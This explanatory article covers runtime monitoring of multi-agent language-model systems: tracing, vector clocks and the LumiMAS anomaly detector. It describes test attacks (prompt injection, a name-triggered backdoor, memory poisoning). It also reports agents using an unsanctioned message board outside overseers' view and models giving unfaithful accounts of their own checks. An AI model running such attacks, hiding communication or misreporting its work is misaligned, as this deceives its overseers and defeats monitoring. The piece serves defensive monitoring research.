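# Monitoring and Explaining Multi-Agent AI Systems at Runtime

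## What does it mean to explain a multi-agent system while it runs?

An agent is a program that chooses actions, calls tools such as a search engine, and sends messages. Most agents in current research run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that use one another's outputs as inputs. Developers use such systems to divide long jobs into roles. For example, one agent might plan a piece of software while others write and test the code. But a mistake by one agent can show up several steps later in another agent's work, and people who read only the second agent's log may not find the cause.

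Runtime monitoring tries to explain what multi-agent systems do by watching them from outside. A monitor is a separate process that reads records of a run and reports on it. It relies mainly on the trace, an ordered record of one run's model calls, tool calls and messages, with their timing. Much of the theory comes from two older fields: distributed systems, where engineers follow one request across many machines, and runtime verification, which checks a program's execution against formal rules. Most of the evidence on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

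### How one agent affects another

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes an agent as a loop. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory mₜ. It retrieves the relevant part of that memory, cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ), and reasons over it and the observation, rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ). A planning function turns the goal and the reasoning into a series of intended actions. The agent picks one action, uₜ, and a tool returns a result, oₜ. The agent then adds hₜ, which consists of the observation, action and result, to its memory, mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ). Both the choice of action and the tool's result can be random, so the same agent may act differently on the same input.

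Other agents can affect this loop at several points. Their messages become part of the agent's observation. They can change what the agent retrieves by updating shared memory, a store that several agents can read and write. They can also set its goal by delegating a task to it.

An invented newsroom system has three agents: a researcher, a checker and a writer. An editor asks the writer for a short article about a city's buses, and the writer asks the researcher to find passenger numbers. The researcher finds a table that gives 42, in units of 100,000 passengers, but misreads the unit as a million and puts 42 million into the shared notes instead of 4.2 million. It then sends the figure to the checker for approval. The checker compares the message with the shared notes, finds that they match, and approves it, so the writer publishes a figure ten times too large.

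An inter-agent cause is something one agent did, or failed to do, that changed what another agent did. The newsroom run has at least two, the researcher's figure and the checker's approval. The checker's log contains two matching numbers and an approval, and the writer's log contains the approved figure and an article that uses it. The original table is in the researcher's log, but anyone looking for the error has to know to open that log and has to doubt a number the checker already approved. Errors are harder to trace in longer runs. Qi and colleagues describe how a single invented fact or misdirected message can spread through successive rounds until the later failures hide the original one.

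### Four questions about a run

The editor might use a monitor to answer any of four questions about the article. The answers can differ, and a method that works well for one question may be useless for another.

An anomaly is a run, or part of one, that departs from a model of normal runs. The run that produced the bus article probably would not count, because it had an ordinary length and the usual messages, and the checker approved the figure, as it does on most days. If the checker had caught the error and sent the figure back, the run would have looked more unusual because it would have taken longer, even though the outcome would have been good.

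The kind of fault matters because the editor would respond quite differently if the researcher had misread a genuine table than if somebody had planted a false one. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring framework that separates detecting a fault from classifying it. One layer flags unusual runs. A language-model agent then assigns each flagged run to a type of fault, and another agent looks for the source. In tests, the classifying agent tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces by itself, so a monitor can correctly flag a run as unusual and still misidentify the fault.

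When the editor asks where a failure started, the answer should name an agent and a step. Researchers call this failure attribution. In the bus article, the failure started with the researcher agent, when it read the table. The source-finding agent in LumiMAS gives this kind of answer. It works through the log chronologically, names the first agent that introduced the abnormal behaviour, and writes out the chain of events from there to the failure.

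Answering "What would have happened otherwise?" requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have followed had one thing been different. It is the only one of the four questions that is causal in the full sense. The article would presumably have been right if the researcher had written 4.2 million, and probably also if the checker had opened the original table. If the checker had instead rejected the figure without giving a reason, the researcher might have corrected it, or might have misread the table again and sent back the same 42 million. The log records only what did happen, so nobody can tell from it which of these would have followed. To find out, somebody has to rerun the system from that step with the checker's action changed, and do so several times because the agents' behaviour involves chance.

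*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that most attribution methods infer responsibility from recorded runs alone. According to the review, such evidence can identify a plausible source, but association does not show that changing the source would have changed the outcome.

Even a complete set of counterfactual answers doesn't settle where to put the blame, because correcting any one of several steps could have saved the bus article. A common convention in research is to blame the earliest of these, called the decisive error step, which here is the researcher's. The editor may still prefer to repair the checker, since it will receive wrong figures from other sources too.

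### Verdicts during a run and verdicts afterwards

The timing of a warning matters to the editor as much as its content. If it arrives between the checker's approval and publication, the editor could stop the article, but by the next morning the editor can only publish a correction.

Wang and colleagues call an analysis online if it can work on records as they appear and give its main result while the agents are still running, and offline if it needs the completed record. They compare nine methods for detecting anomalies and sixteen for diagnosing failures. Five of the detectors and all sixteen diagnostic methods are offline. Diagnosis naturally comes late, because the survey defines it as starting from a failure that somebody has already observed. Still, 21 of the 25 methods could not have warned the editor in time.

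The online label also needs care, because a method that can run online may have been tested only on finished logs. LumiMAS is among the four detectors that the survey counts as online, and Solomon and colleagues describe it as a real-time system, but they evaluated it on collected logs. For each application, they recorded more than 2,000 normal runs, then scored the detector on a separate set of 200 logs, half of which contained failures. The detector took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision, which is fast enough to keep pace with the agents. However, that figure is the time taken to judge an existing log. It doesn't measure how much of a run the detector must see before its verdict becomes reliable, which matters more to an editor trying to stop an article. Many other methods described as monitoring have also been tested only on finished logs.

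### MAST, a taxonomy of failures

To classify a fault, a monitor needs a list of fault types. Several papers take theirs from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts examined 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into fourteen modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
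|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

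Three annotators labelled 15 traces to test whether different people would apply these labels in the same way. Their agreement was κ = 0.88. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If pₑ were 0.5, a κ of 0.88 would mean that the annotators agreed on 94% of the labels.

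Cemri and colleagues also released a larger collection of 1,642 traces. A language model supplied most of the labels, and its agreement with human annotators was lower, at κ = 0.77. The higher figure for agreement between humans comes from 15 traces, while estimates of how common each failure is in the larger collection depend on the model's labels. People can also agree on a label without agreeing on the cause. For example, three people can all recognise a bad check without knowing whether a better one would have made the run succeed.

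The bus article partly fits the taxonomy. The checker's approval is clearly a case of checking incorrectly, but none of the fourteen modes covers misreading a table, so the label applies to the checker even though the error occurred one step earlier. Real systems fail similarly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without verifying that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The paper classifies this case under task verification. In another of its cases, agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, which did not cleanly match any single mode.

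Part of the difficulty is that the 150 traces behind MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator (a component that directs them) and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. When each agent keeps its own private context, three of MAST's failure modes do not arise: losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps. Other failures appear that MAST does not include. Giving each failure only one name also causes trouble. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a taxonomy that allows several labels per run because several causes may interact, and this suits the newsroom better. However, its corpus contains only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so there are no successful runs to compare them with to tell whether a given pattern makes failure more likely or is simply common.

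### Why explaining each model does not explain the system

Researchers already have many techniques for explaining a single model. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that the editor cannot explain the whole system by applying these techniques to the researcher, the checker and the writer in turn and combining the results. They accept that the techniques work well on single components, particularly those that process images or other raw input. Their paper, from January 2026, is a review and an argument, and it reports no experiment of its own.

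SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its input features, using the Shapley value from game theory. For each feature, it considers every group of the other features, measures how much the output changes when the feature joins the group, and takes a weighted average of the changes. With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, and SHAP assumes that every group gives a meaningful output. This assumption fails for agentic systems because their parts depend on one another. For example, if the component that takes in information is removed, the other components have nothing to work on.

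In the newsroom, the three agents can form eight groups, counting the empty one. If the writer publishes only figures that the researcher has found and the checker has approved, only the full group publishes anything. If a published article scores 1 and no article scores 0, each agent's Shapley value is exactly one third, regardless of which agent made the mistake.

This is a good argument against removing agents to see what they contribute, but a weaker one against dividing credit in general. Instead of removing the researcher, one could replace it with a version that reads the table correctly, so that every group would produce an article to score. But each score would require another run of the system, so the explanation would no longer come from the original records.

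Zhu and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which is that different explanation methods use different units. A saliency map marks the pixels that influenced an image model, attention weights mark words, and an execution log lists actions. An investigator who has all three still has no common scale for deciding whether a failure came from looking at the wrong thing or choosing the wrong tool. Errors can also take several steps to become visible. In the paper's example, an error at step t limits the reasoning at t+2, affects the choice of tool at t+4 and causes a visible failure only at t+7. An accurate explanation of the action at any one of those steps can still leave the failure of the whole sequence unexplained. Zhu and colleagues also found no interpretability methods that show which message an agent misunderstood, or whether two agents shared the same context.

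Asking the agents to explain themselves is an obvious but risky shortcut. Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that a language model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that does not match the computation behind its answer. The checker in the newsroom might well report that it had verified the figure even if it had not.

Their last difficulty comes from systems that serve many users at once. They argue that when requests overlap, it becomes intractable to work out which one failed and whether the fault lay in a decision or in competition for resources. That seems too strong for identifying the failed request. If the newsroom prepares forty articles at the same time, the editor can match each approval to its article as long as every message carries its request's identifier. But the editor cannot tell from the identifier whether one article's agents slowed down or disturbed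 another's.

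## What do traces record, and how do they link one agent's work to another's?

In the newsroom example, only the researcher's log contains the table that the researcher misread. A trace links the three agents' logs, so an investigator can work back from the published article to the checker's approval and then to the researcher. Engineers developed tracing for web services long before anyone built agents on language models.

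### How a trace is made

Instrumentation is code that records what a program does while it runs. Developers often build it into the framework that runs the agents, so that model calls, tool calls and handoffs all pass through it. When an operation begins, the instrumentation opens a span, which is a record of that operation. It records a name, a start time, an identifier for the span, and the identifier of the parent span, which belongs to the operation that started this one. When the operation ends, the instrumentation adds the end time and any error, then sends the span to a store. All spans from one run have the same trace identifier, so the store can gather them and use the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

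A simple trace of the bus article might contain six spans:

| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The writer's whole job |
| 2 | 1 | The researcher's work |
| 3 | 2 | The tool call that fetches the table |
| 4 | 2 | The checker's work |
| 5 | 4 | The model call in which the checker compares the figures |
| 6 | 1 | The model call in which the writer finishes the article |

If all three agents run in one process, the instrumentation can look up the current span in memory whenever it opens a new one. If the checker runs on another machine, the researcher's request has to carry the identifiers, which engineers call context propagation. For web requests, a World Wide Web Consortium standard called Trace Context defines a header with four fields: a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte identifier for the calling span, and a set of flags, one of which shows whether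 the caller may be recording the trace. The instrumentation on the checker's machine reads the header, reuses the trace identifier and makes the caller's span the parent of its own. If a program along the way drops the header, the checker's spans start a new trace, and no identifier connects them to the researcher.

Much of this design comes from Dapper, which Google built to follow a request through the many machines that help to answer it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) compares the system with "black-box" methods, which work without shared identifiers and use statistics to infer which messages belong together. Those methods need no changes to the programs, but they need more data and are less accurate. Google could add identifiers with little work because nearly all its applications used the same few libraries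 for communication and threading, and only those libraries had to be instrumented. Agents run on many frameworks, and a developer who combines several frameworks has to make each one pass the identifiers on.

A tree also leaves some links out. The checker sends its approval to the writer, so span 6 depends on span 4, but the tree records only span 6's link to its parent, span 1. An investigator can guess the missing connection from the spans' times. To record it, the instrumentation would have to add a span link, which is a pointer from one span to another. OpenTelemetry's general tracing format allows a span to have any number of these links.

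### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover model calls and agent operations, and refer to related conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. OpenTelemetry's detailed rules for agents are in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. An April 2026 version defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. OpenTelemetry describes the separate spans for model calls in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

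The April 2026 documents mark every field specific to generative AI as Development, meaning that names and rules may still change. That month, OpenTelemetry split the span for invoking an agent into client and internal versions and added a span for a whole workflow. In May the project moved this work to a separate OpenTelemetry repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old overview, says the project no longer maintains that page at its old location.

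OpenTelemetry says that tools following version 1.36.0 or earlier should not change their default output, and should produce the latest experimental format only if a user opts in. Two agents can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names, so anyone building a monitor that reads both has to know which version each one follows.

The rules for invoking an agent in the April documents divide up roughly as follows:

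| Subject | What the span can record | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Type of operation; model provider | Required |
| Agent | Identifier, name, version, description | Required where applicable or available |
| Context | Identifiers for the conversation and the data source | Required where applicable or available |
| Model settings and use | Model that answered, temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | Recommended |
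| Messages | Instructions to the model, chat history, replies | Opt-in |
| Tools | Definitions of the tools available to the agent | Opt-in, and not recommended by default because of their size |

A token in this table is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Developers must switch on anything marked opt-in. In the standard's examples, tool calls and their results appear inside the messages, and a shared identifier matches each result to its call. If the newsroom's developers leave message recording off, the trace can show that the writer invoked the researcher, that the researcher invoked the checker, and how many tokens each model call used. But the model-call spans will contain neither the 42 nor its unit, so the editor could see which agents took part but not find the mistake.

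Turning on message recording solves most of this problem. The researcher's chat history would then contain the original table, and its next reply would contain the wrong figure. It can still be hard to tell who wrote a message, because the examples label each one with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. A message from one agent to another might well be labeled user, as a person's would. To identify the sender, an investigator needs the agent's name in the message or a link to the span that produced it.

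### Happened-before and vector clocks

The identifiers show which operation started which. To find everything that could have affected the published figure, an investigator needs a more general relation. Leslie Lamport defined it in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He wrote a → b for "a happened before b" and gave three rules:

1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
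2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events a and b are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a holds, however far apart their wall-clock times are. Lamport's relation doesn't use wall clocks, which is convenient because the clocks of two machines rarely agree exactly.

Lamport also proposed giving each process a counter. When a process receives a message, it moves its counter past the number on the message. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before one with a higher number. Colin Fidge's *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* (1988) and Friedemann Mattern's *Virtual Time and Global States of Distributed Systems* (1989) solved this with vector clocks, in which each process keeps a counter for every process.

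In the newsroom, each agent would keep a list of three counters, in the order researcher, checker, writer. All start at zero. At every event, an agent adds one to its own counter. It attaches the whole list to each message it sends. An agent that receives a message takes the larger value at each position, comparing its own list with the attached one, and then adds one to its own counter. Suppose the writer drafts an opening paragraph while it waits for the figure. The run then has these clock values:

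| Event | Clock (researcher, checker, writer) |
|---|---|
| Writer asks the researcher for passenger numbers | (0, 0, 1) |
| Writer drafts the opening paragraph | (0, 0, 2) |
| Researcher receives the request | (1, 0, 1) |
| Researcher misreads the table | (2, 0, 1) |
| Researcher puts 42 million into the shared notes | (3, 0, 1) |
| Researcher sends the figure to the checker | (4, 0, 1) |
| Checker receives the figure | (4, 1, 1) |
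| Checker compares it with the notes | (4, 2, 1) |
| Checker sends its approval to the writer | (4, 3, 1) |
| Writer receives the approval | (4, 3, 3) |
| Writer publishes the article | (4, 3, 4) |

When the approval arrives, the writer's own list is (0, 0, 2) and the attached list is (4, 3, 1). The writer takes the larger value in each position, which gives (4, 3, 2), then adds one to its own entry for the receipt, which gives (4, 3, 3).

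Event a happened before event b exactly when no counter in a's list exceeds the matching counter in b's, and at least one is smaller. The misreading has (2, 0, 1) and the publication has (4, 3, 4), so the misreading happened before the publication and could have influenced it. The draft opening paragraph has (0, 0, 2), which is lower than the misreading's list in the researcher's position but higher in the writer's, so the two events are concurrent. The draft therefore cannot have caused the misreading through any channel that the clocks cover. Lamport's single counters would have given the draft 2 and the misreading 3, and an investigator could not have told from those numbers that the events were unconnected.

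The relation a → b means only that a could have affected b. All ten earlier events in the table, including the writer's harmless request, happened before the publication, and the clocks do not show which of them affected it. The clock values would be the same if the checker had approved whatever it received without comparing anything. A language model may receive a message and not use it, but a clock records only that the message arrived.

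Clocks are most useful for ruling out causes, and in many agent systems they rule out little. The eleven events form 55 pairs, of which only seven are concurrent, and all seven involve the opening paragraph. If the writer had waited, all the events would have formed a single sequence, and the clocks would have ruled out only influence backwards in time. In a system where hundreds of agents work in parallel, the method could rule out far more possible causes.

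### Where the links break

Vector clocks can exclude a cause only if they cover every channel between the agents. If the researcher sends no message and the checker instead looks at the shared notes from time to time, approving any new figure it finds, the checker's clock has nothing to merge. The checker reads the notes at (0, 1, 0) and sends its approval at (0, 2, 0), and the writer publishes at (0, 2, 4). The publication now appears concurrent with the researcher's misreading at (2, 0, 1), so the clocks would wrongly rule out the misreading as a cause.

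To restore the link, the notes have to store each entry with the clock and identity of the agent that wrote it, and the instrumentation has to record which version of the entry an agent reads. With the researcher's (3, 0, 1) stored beside the figure, the checker would read it at (3, 1, 1) and the writer would publish at (3, 2, 4), which places publication after the misreading. Files need the same records. The data-source field in OpenTelemetry's agent span identifies a store such as a database, so it doesn't distinguish between versions when several agents keep overwriting the same entry. A monitor also needs a record of which entries an agent retrieved, because the agent may take only a few items from a large memory.

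Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody instrumented. One might leave text on a web page that another reads, or start a program that sends a message by itself. The research organisation METR reported, for example, that OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. Recording at the boundary of the system can catch some of this traffic. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses small programs in the operating system to observe both the encrypted connections to the model and the files and processes an agent touches. The extra record here is a log of everything that crosses the boundary, including the process responsible and, where the developers control the message format, the trace identifier inside the message. Without that identifier, an investigator has to match messages by content and time.

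When an agent merges parallel work, a trace can also lose track of which input the agent used. Suppose the writer asks two researchers for the passenger number, receives 4.2 million from one and 42 million from the other, and chooses the second. A span with one parent cannot represent both sources. Span links to each researcher's answer would show that both were available, and a vector clock would place both before the article, but neither method would show which answer the writer used. To show that, the writer's step has to record the identifier of the answer it selected, or of every answer it combined. If the writer's model blends several answers in a single reply, even a complete list of inputs doesn't show how each one affected the reply. Dapper has a related problem when a program processes several requests together, because the whole batch can appear under just one of them.

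To limit the volume of data, many tracing systems record only a sample of runs. Dapper keeps or drops whole traces, because if each program chose separately which spans to keep, some spans would be stored without their parents. But this doesn't protect links between runs. If Monday's run writes a figure into shared memory and Tuesday's run reads it, the sample may include only Tuesday's trace, which then points to a run missing from the record. Keeping the identifiers, links and memory versions from every run would preserve these connections, and developers could then keep the message text for only a sample.

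Sampling also catches common problems more reliably than rare ones. If a system keeps one trace in 1,024 at random and ten runs go wrong, the chance of keeping even one of them is about 1%. If the system instead decides whether to keep a trace after the run ends, it can keep every run that produced an error. That would not have helped the editor, because the bus article's run finished without any error the software could detect.

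Shortening a recorded message keeps the link between two agents' work but loses some of the content passed between them. OpenTelemetry allows tools to filter or shorten recorded messages. If the record of the table stops before the line that gives its unit, an investigator will see that the researcher received a table and wrote 42 million, but won't know that the figure was wrong. A useful record would include the original length, a marker at the cut and a reference to the full text in another store. It should also show whether the text was shortened by the recording tool or by the agent framework, which may drop old messages to fit a model's input limit. If the framework removed the unit before the model received the table, the framework caused the error. A record of the exact text sent to the model would show whether this happened.

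Missing or inconsistent timestamps are easier to repair. If the checker's machine runs two seconds slow, its approval may appear to precede the request. A client always sends a request before the server receives it, and the server replies before the client receives the answer. Sigelman and colleagues used this order to put upper and lower bounds on the server's times. Agent messages allow the same reasoning. If each agent numbers its own events and each message has an identifier, an investigator can restore the happened-before order without any times. The durations remain unknown, including how long the checker spent on the figure.

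### How well current methods preserve the links

Wang and colleagues compare sixteen studies of agent logging, which generally record individual model and tool calls in detail but record interactions between agents less consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that the records must preserve which agents took part in an exchange and how their actions were connected, as well as logging both ends. Some methods do keep these relations. ReDel records messages between agents and the links formed when agents create other agents. Another method passes requests through a shared gateway and keeps an identifier for each delegated task.

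Most of the sixteen put their instrumentation inside the agent framework. This captures details such as an agent's role and current task, but only for programs that use the framework. Observation from outside covers more programs but reveals less about what the agents were doing, and Wang and colleagues find that few methods combine the two. Permissions and reasoning appear in fewer logs than inputs and outputs do. Later analysis can try to recover missing reasoning. For example, a tool called Watson reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The result is a hypothesis, and an investigator shouldn't treat it as a record of what occurred.

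According to the survey, no later analysis can faithfully recover evidence that a system failed to record. This seems right for content, since nobody can recover the unit in the researcher's table from the number 42 million. But the order of events can sometimes be recovered, as the bounds on server times show. The survey covers published research and excludes industrial documents without enough technical detail, so it may not represent what companies record privately.

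A common format would not make traces fully comparable, because Wang and colleagues find that records with the same structure can have different meanings in different frameworks. One framework might open an agent span for each reply, while another opens one for an entire conversation. If a monitor counted spans to measure how often agents hand over work, its figures for the two frameworks would not be comparable.

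### What tracing costs

The best-known measurements of tracing overhead come from Dapper. Creating and closing a span took about 0.2 microseconds. When Google traced every request in a web-search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by about 1.5%. When it traced one request in sixteen, latency rose by 2.1%, within the experimental error of 2.5%. Searches are short and involve many machines, so tracing takes a noticeable share of the total time. An agent's model call often lasts seconds, so the relative overhead should usually be much smaller. Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight adds less than 3% overhead.

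There is little other evidence on the overhead of logging in agent systems. Wang and colleagues compare logging methods on ten criteria, none of which covers it. They do describe a system that uses a language model to convert records to a common format during a run, and its processing slowed as simultaneous events became more numerous and complex. Anyone designing a monitor to warn an editor before publication would need to allow for that delay.

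Storage is likely to be the larger burden. Dapper spans averaged only 426 bytes, yet Google's production clusters generated more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day. Agent spans that record messages can be far larger, because the recorded input is the chat history sent to the model, and many agents resend the whole history with every call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the trace contains 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens after n calls. Fifty calls give 1,275,000 tokens, of which only 50,000 are distinct. At four bytes per token, that is about 5 megabytes instead of 0.2. Storing each message once and having later spans refer to it would remove most of the repetition without losing any links.

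Recording enough to diagnose failures is hard to reconcile with privacy. Google recorded the names of the procedures its programs called but left out the data they passed, unless developers chose to add their own notes. OpenTelemetry also leaves messages out by default and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that private information can pass between agents without appearing in the final output, so a complete trace of a multi-agent system may preserve private data that the user never sees.

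One compromise is to keep message texts in a separate store with stricter access and put only a cryptographic hash in the trace. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and identical texts produce identical hashes. By comparing hashes, the editor could confirm that the checker received exactly what the researcher sent, without opening either message. However, a short message can sometimes be guessed from its hash. Anyone who suspects that a message contains only a passenger number can hash every plausible number and look for a match, unless the system mixes a secret key into the calculation.

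## How do anomaly detectors pick out an unusual run?

Once the newsroom has stored enough traces, a monitor can learn what normal runs look like and raise an alarm when a new one differs. Training it doesn't require anyone to list the possible faults in advance or label thousands of failures. But the method depends on failures looking different from normal runs, and the bus article's run looked much like any other.

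### How LumiMAS turns a run into numbers

LumiMAS records seven types of event: the start and end of the application, the start and end of an agent's work, model calls, tool uses and errors. Solomon and colleagues derive two descriptions of the run from this log.

The first consists of 35 execution features for each piece of work an agent does, including the total time, the longest gap between steps, the number of tokens, failed tool calls, the length of the final output and the number of repeated actions. They mostly measure how long an agent took and how much it wrote, and have little to do with what the text means.

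The second description covers the text. A small language model converts each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so a run with twelve model calls becomes a sequence of twelve lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps detect when an agent goes off topic. This would probably not help with the bus article, because "42 million passengers" and "4.2 million passengers" differ only by a decimal point and are likely to have very similar embeddings.

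### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a shorter code and then rebuild the input from that code. LumiMAS trains one autoencoder on the execution features and another on the embeddings, using only normal runs. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network learns the patterns that recur in normal runs and usually rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately. Both autoencoders are LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward from earlier items.

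The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

E = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here d is the number of values. The detector raises an alarm when E exceeds a threshold, τ.

The invented numbers below describe the checker's work in two newsroom runs. It approves the wrong bus figure in the first run, and catches an error and sends the figure back in the second. Each feature is scaled so that 0 is the average for normal runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

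| Feature | Wrong approval: actual | Wrong approval: rebuilt | Correct rejection: actual | Correct rejection: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Tokens | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Model calls | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

For the checker's wrong approval, every difference is 0.1 in size, so E = (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.01. For its correct rejection, the differences are 1.2, 0.6 and 2.0, so E = (1.44 + 0.36 + 4.00)/3 ≈ 1.93. With τ = 0.5, the detector flags the correct rejection and misses the wrong approval.

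Breaking down the error also shows the editor which measurement was most unusual. In the second run, it was the number of model calls, which contributes 4.00 of the 5.80 total. To learn why the checker made the extra calls, the editor still has to read the log.

Averaging can hide a brief problem in a long run. If the correct rejection were one of thirty pieces of work and the other twenty-nine each had an error of 0.01, the average would be about 0.07, well below the threshold. The applications in the LumiMAS tests have only three to five agents. Solomon and colleagues also tried logs with ten agents, but measured only how long the detector took (0.157 seconds).

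A third autoencoder combines the two descriptions. In a travel-planning application, it receives 64 numbers from the execution network's code and 32 from the text network's code, and is trained to reconstruct all 96. A high reconstruction error could reveal an unusual combination, such as a routine answer after an exceptionally long search. But the third network cannot use any information that the first two left out of their codes. The 96 numbers also have no individual meanings, so the editor could not trace a high error back to a feature such as model calls.

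Solomon and colleagues set each threshold to the value with the highest F1 score on 200 labelled logs, half of which contained failures. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that are real failures and recall R is the share of failures that raise an alarm. The networks learn without examples of failure, but this way of choosing the threshold needs them. A newsroom with only normal runs would have to choose τ another way, perhaps by deciding how many false alarms it could tolerate, and its detection rates could be quite different.

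LumiMAS also scores finished work, because its LSTM networks read each sequence in both directions and features such as total duration exist only once an agent has finished. Scoring partial runs would require a separate threshold.

### What LumiMAS detected

Five of the seven test applications ran on the CrewAI framework and two on LangGraph. Solomon and colleagues built two of the seven to provoke failures that arise in the model itself. In HalluCheck, one agent answers a question about a passage, a second checks whether the passage supports the answer, and a third tries to guess the original question. If the second agent approves a wrong answer, the run counts as a hallucination. The newsroom's checker made essentially the same mistake. BiasCheck uses multiple-choice questions about stereotypes.

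In the other applications, the researchers attacked the agents. Direct prompt injection puts hostile instructions in the user's request. One version forced the agent to produce output in an invalid format, which wasted time and tokens. Another supplied false information, and a third planted a backdoor that took effect when an agent had a particular name. Indirect prompt injection put instructions on a web page that caused the agent to follow links repeatedly. Memory poisoning placed false information in a database that the agents consulted.

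The table gives results for the CrewAI applications, whose agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of failures that raised an alarm, and the second is the percentage of normal runs that did.

| Fault | Execution features | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 63.8 / 12.8 | 63.2 / 20.0 | 64.6 / 11.6 |
| Bias | 63.4 / 46.2 | 66.6 / 44.2 | 65.4 / 32.6 |
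| Direct injection (mean of three attacks) | 82.6 / 40.0 | 86.5 / 23.4 | 84.2 / 23.8 |
| Indirect injection | 97.2 / 8.6 | 91.2 / 9.2 | 94.2 / 6.0 |
| Memory poisoning | 80.0 / 75.4 | 71.2 / 28.2 | 60.8 / 65.4 |

All three detectors did well on indirect injection, probably because repeatedly following links makes a run look very different from a normal one. The combined detector did slightly worse than guessing on memory poisoning, since it flagged a larger share of normal runs than of poisoned ones.

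If the three direct attacks count separately, the combined detector caught 77% of failures on average and raised false alarms on 27% of normal runs. The text detector did slightly better, at 79% and 25% when averaged the same way, so the results don't really support Solomon and colleagues' description of the combined detector as the most stable of their three. The text detector's lead comes from memory poisoning. Without that fault, the combined detector is more accurate, at 79.6% against 78.1%.

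They also tried merging the features before compressing them. This raised accuracy on memory poisoning from 47.7% to 71.9% but lowered it on hallucination from 76.5% to 67.7%. So the best way to combine the features depends on the type of fault, which a newsroom doesn't usually know in advance.

Solomon and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge each agent's input and output. It recognised bias with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the combined detector, but its accuracy on hallucination was only 57.4%, compared with the detector's 76.5%. The fastest judge took 8.4 seconds per log on average, about 148 times as long as LumiMAS.

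The results also varied with the platform and the model. On a LangGraph application that writes stories, the combined detector caught 99% of the attacks with 1% false alarms. On a LangGraph version of the travel planner, it raised false alarms on 38% of normal runs. When the HalluCheck agents used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, accuracy fell to 60.5%. Solomon and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's shorter exchanges left the detector less text to work with. An operator would need to test a detector on their own system. Half of the logs in these tests were failures, but real failures are usually rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice.

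### From an alarm to an explanation

The LumiMAS agent that classifies flagged runs can also label a run normal. In a test on 800 logs, it correctly labelled 95% of the normal runs and 78% of the biased ones, but misclassified most cases of hallucination, indirect injection and memory poisoning.

The classifier is more useful for dismissing false alarms. Across the seven tests on CrewAI, adding it to the combined detector reduced the average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10%. Detection also fell, from 76% to 68% on average and from 100% to 83% for the attack that forced invalid output, although Solomon and colleagues describe the loss of true alarms as slight. The classifier also raised the average processing time to between 7 and 13 seconds, depending on the application. The newsroom could reasonably accept that delay when producing an article, but it may be too long for an agent that can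 send money.

The source-finding agent identified the responsible agent more accurately than the GPT-4o judges did after attacks on the system, but slightly less accurately in cases of hallucination and bias.

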